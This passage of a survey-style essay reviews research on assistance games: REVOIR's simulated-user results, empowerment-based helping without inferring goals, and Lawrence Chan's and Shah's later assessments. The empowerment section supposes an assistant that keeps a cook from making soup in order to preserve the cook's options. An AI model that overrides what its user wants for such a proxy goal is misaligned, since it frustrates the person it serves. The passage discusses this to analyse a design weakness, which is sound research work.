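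This is good evidence that an assistant does better by weighing the value of an answer than by constantly asking questions or confidently guessing, at least with simulated users. The simulation is fairly realistic in one respect, because the assistant's internal model of the user differed from the program that played the user. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before it started work, so it could not have made Alice's crust while waiting for her to come home.

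### Helping without guessing the goal

All these systems try to infer what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed skipping that step when there are too many possible goals or nobody can list them. Their assistant instead tries to increase the person's ability to control the environment, so that the person can reach whatever goal they have.

The usual measure of this ability is empowerment, from information theory:

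E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

A is the person's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information between them, in bits. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the person's actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A cook with the ingredients to make either of two dishes has 1 bit of empowerment. If the helper brings ingredients that let the cook make any of eight dishes, this rises to 3 bits, without the helper having to guess which dish the cook wants.

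This avoids the problem that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a reward, because the assistant doesn't infer what the person values from behaviour. It still needs to know what the person can do, and it makes the normative assumption that more control is better, which is often right. But once the stock is in the pot, the cook can make only one of the eight dishes, and the cook's empowerment over the menu falls from 3 bits to 0. An assistant that maximised only empowerment would have a reason to keep the stock away from the pot, even for a cook who wants soup. Someone trying to give up sugar may also want fewer biscuits within reach. Du and colleagues add empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning, so another reward can encourage the assistant to finish the task, but the designer then has to decide how much weight to give each.

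Myers and others continued this approach in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), and Ellis, Myers and others extended it to language-model agents in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). The approach seems most promising early in open-ended work, when many goals are still possible and keeping options open has few drawbacks. It gives less guidance once the person has chosen a goal and wants it achieved.

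### Two verdicts

Lawrence Chan, who led the 2019 work on helping people who are still learning what they like, reviewed it in 2026 in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks the main result is right: an assistant that ignores a person's learning can stop them from ever finding out what they prefer. But Chan worries that the setting may be "so simplified as to be uninteresting", and admits that the paper never explained how to use the insight in a practical algorithm. A small test with data from real people would have been more useful than several of its theorems.

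Chan writes that AI safety researchers hardly built on the paper because assistance games never caught on. By 2022 the standard method was RLHF, which has no human acting alongside the AI and doesn't account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan concludes that the formalisms were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and were not very fruitful as theory.

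The field's small size supports part of this. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists only five outputs, two of which are the empowerment papers that avoid inferring rewards. Shah stopped working on the mathematics too, partly because the 2020 paper had made its point and partly because developing better algorithms for the formal problem seemed a less valuable use of time. But Shah still thinks AI systems should reason as the theory describes, and told TalkRL of plans to keep pushing for this, including in projects at DeepMind.

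Other researchers have continued to use the theory itself. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved the first efficiency guarantees for repeated assistance games. This is evidence against the claim that the theory has stopped producing results, although the guarantees are still far from a working chatbot. Researchers working on open-universe assistance games argue that the theory predicts a familiar fault in language-model agents, which often settle on an interpretation of the request early in a conversation and fail to recover when it is wrong. The tests of GPT-5.4-mini fit that description, but they don't show that an assistance game is the only solution, since a model trained on ratings of whole conversations might also learn to ask clarifying questions.

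Judging by the published work described here, Chan is right that nobody has trained a large commercial assistant by solving the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it. The newer systems borrow the game's structure but give up its guarantees. GOOD comes with no claim of optimality or convergence, and REVOIR uses a language model's judgement in place of the prior, the human model and the reward. These changes make the systems usable with ordinary requests, but their success depends on how accurately a language model predicts people's goals and behaviour. No trial has yet compared either system with an RLHF-trained assistant when real users bring their own goals.
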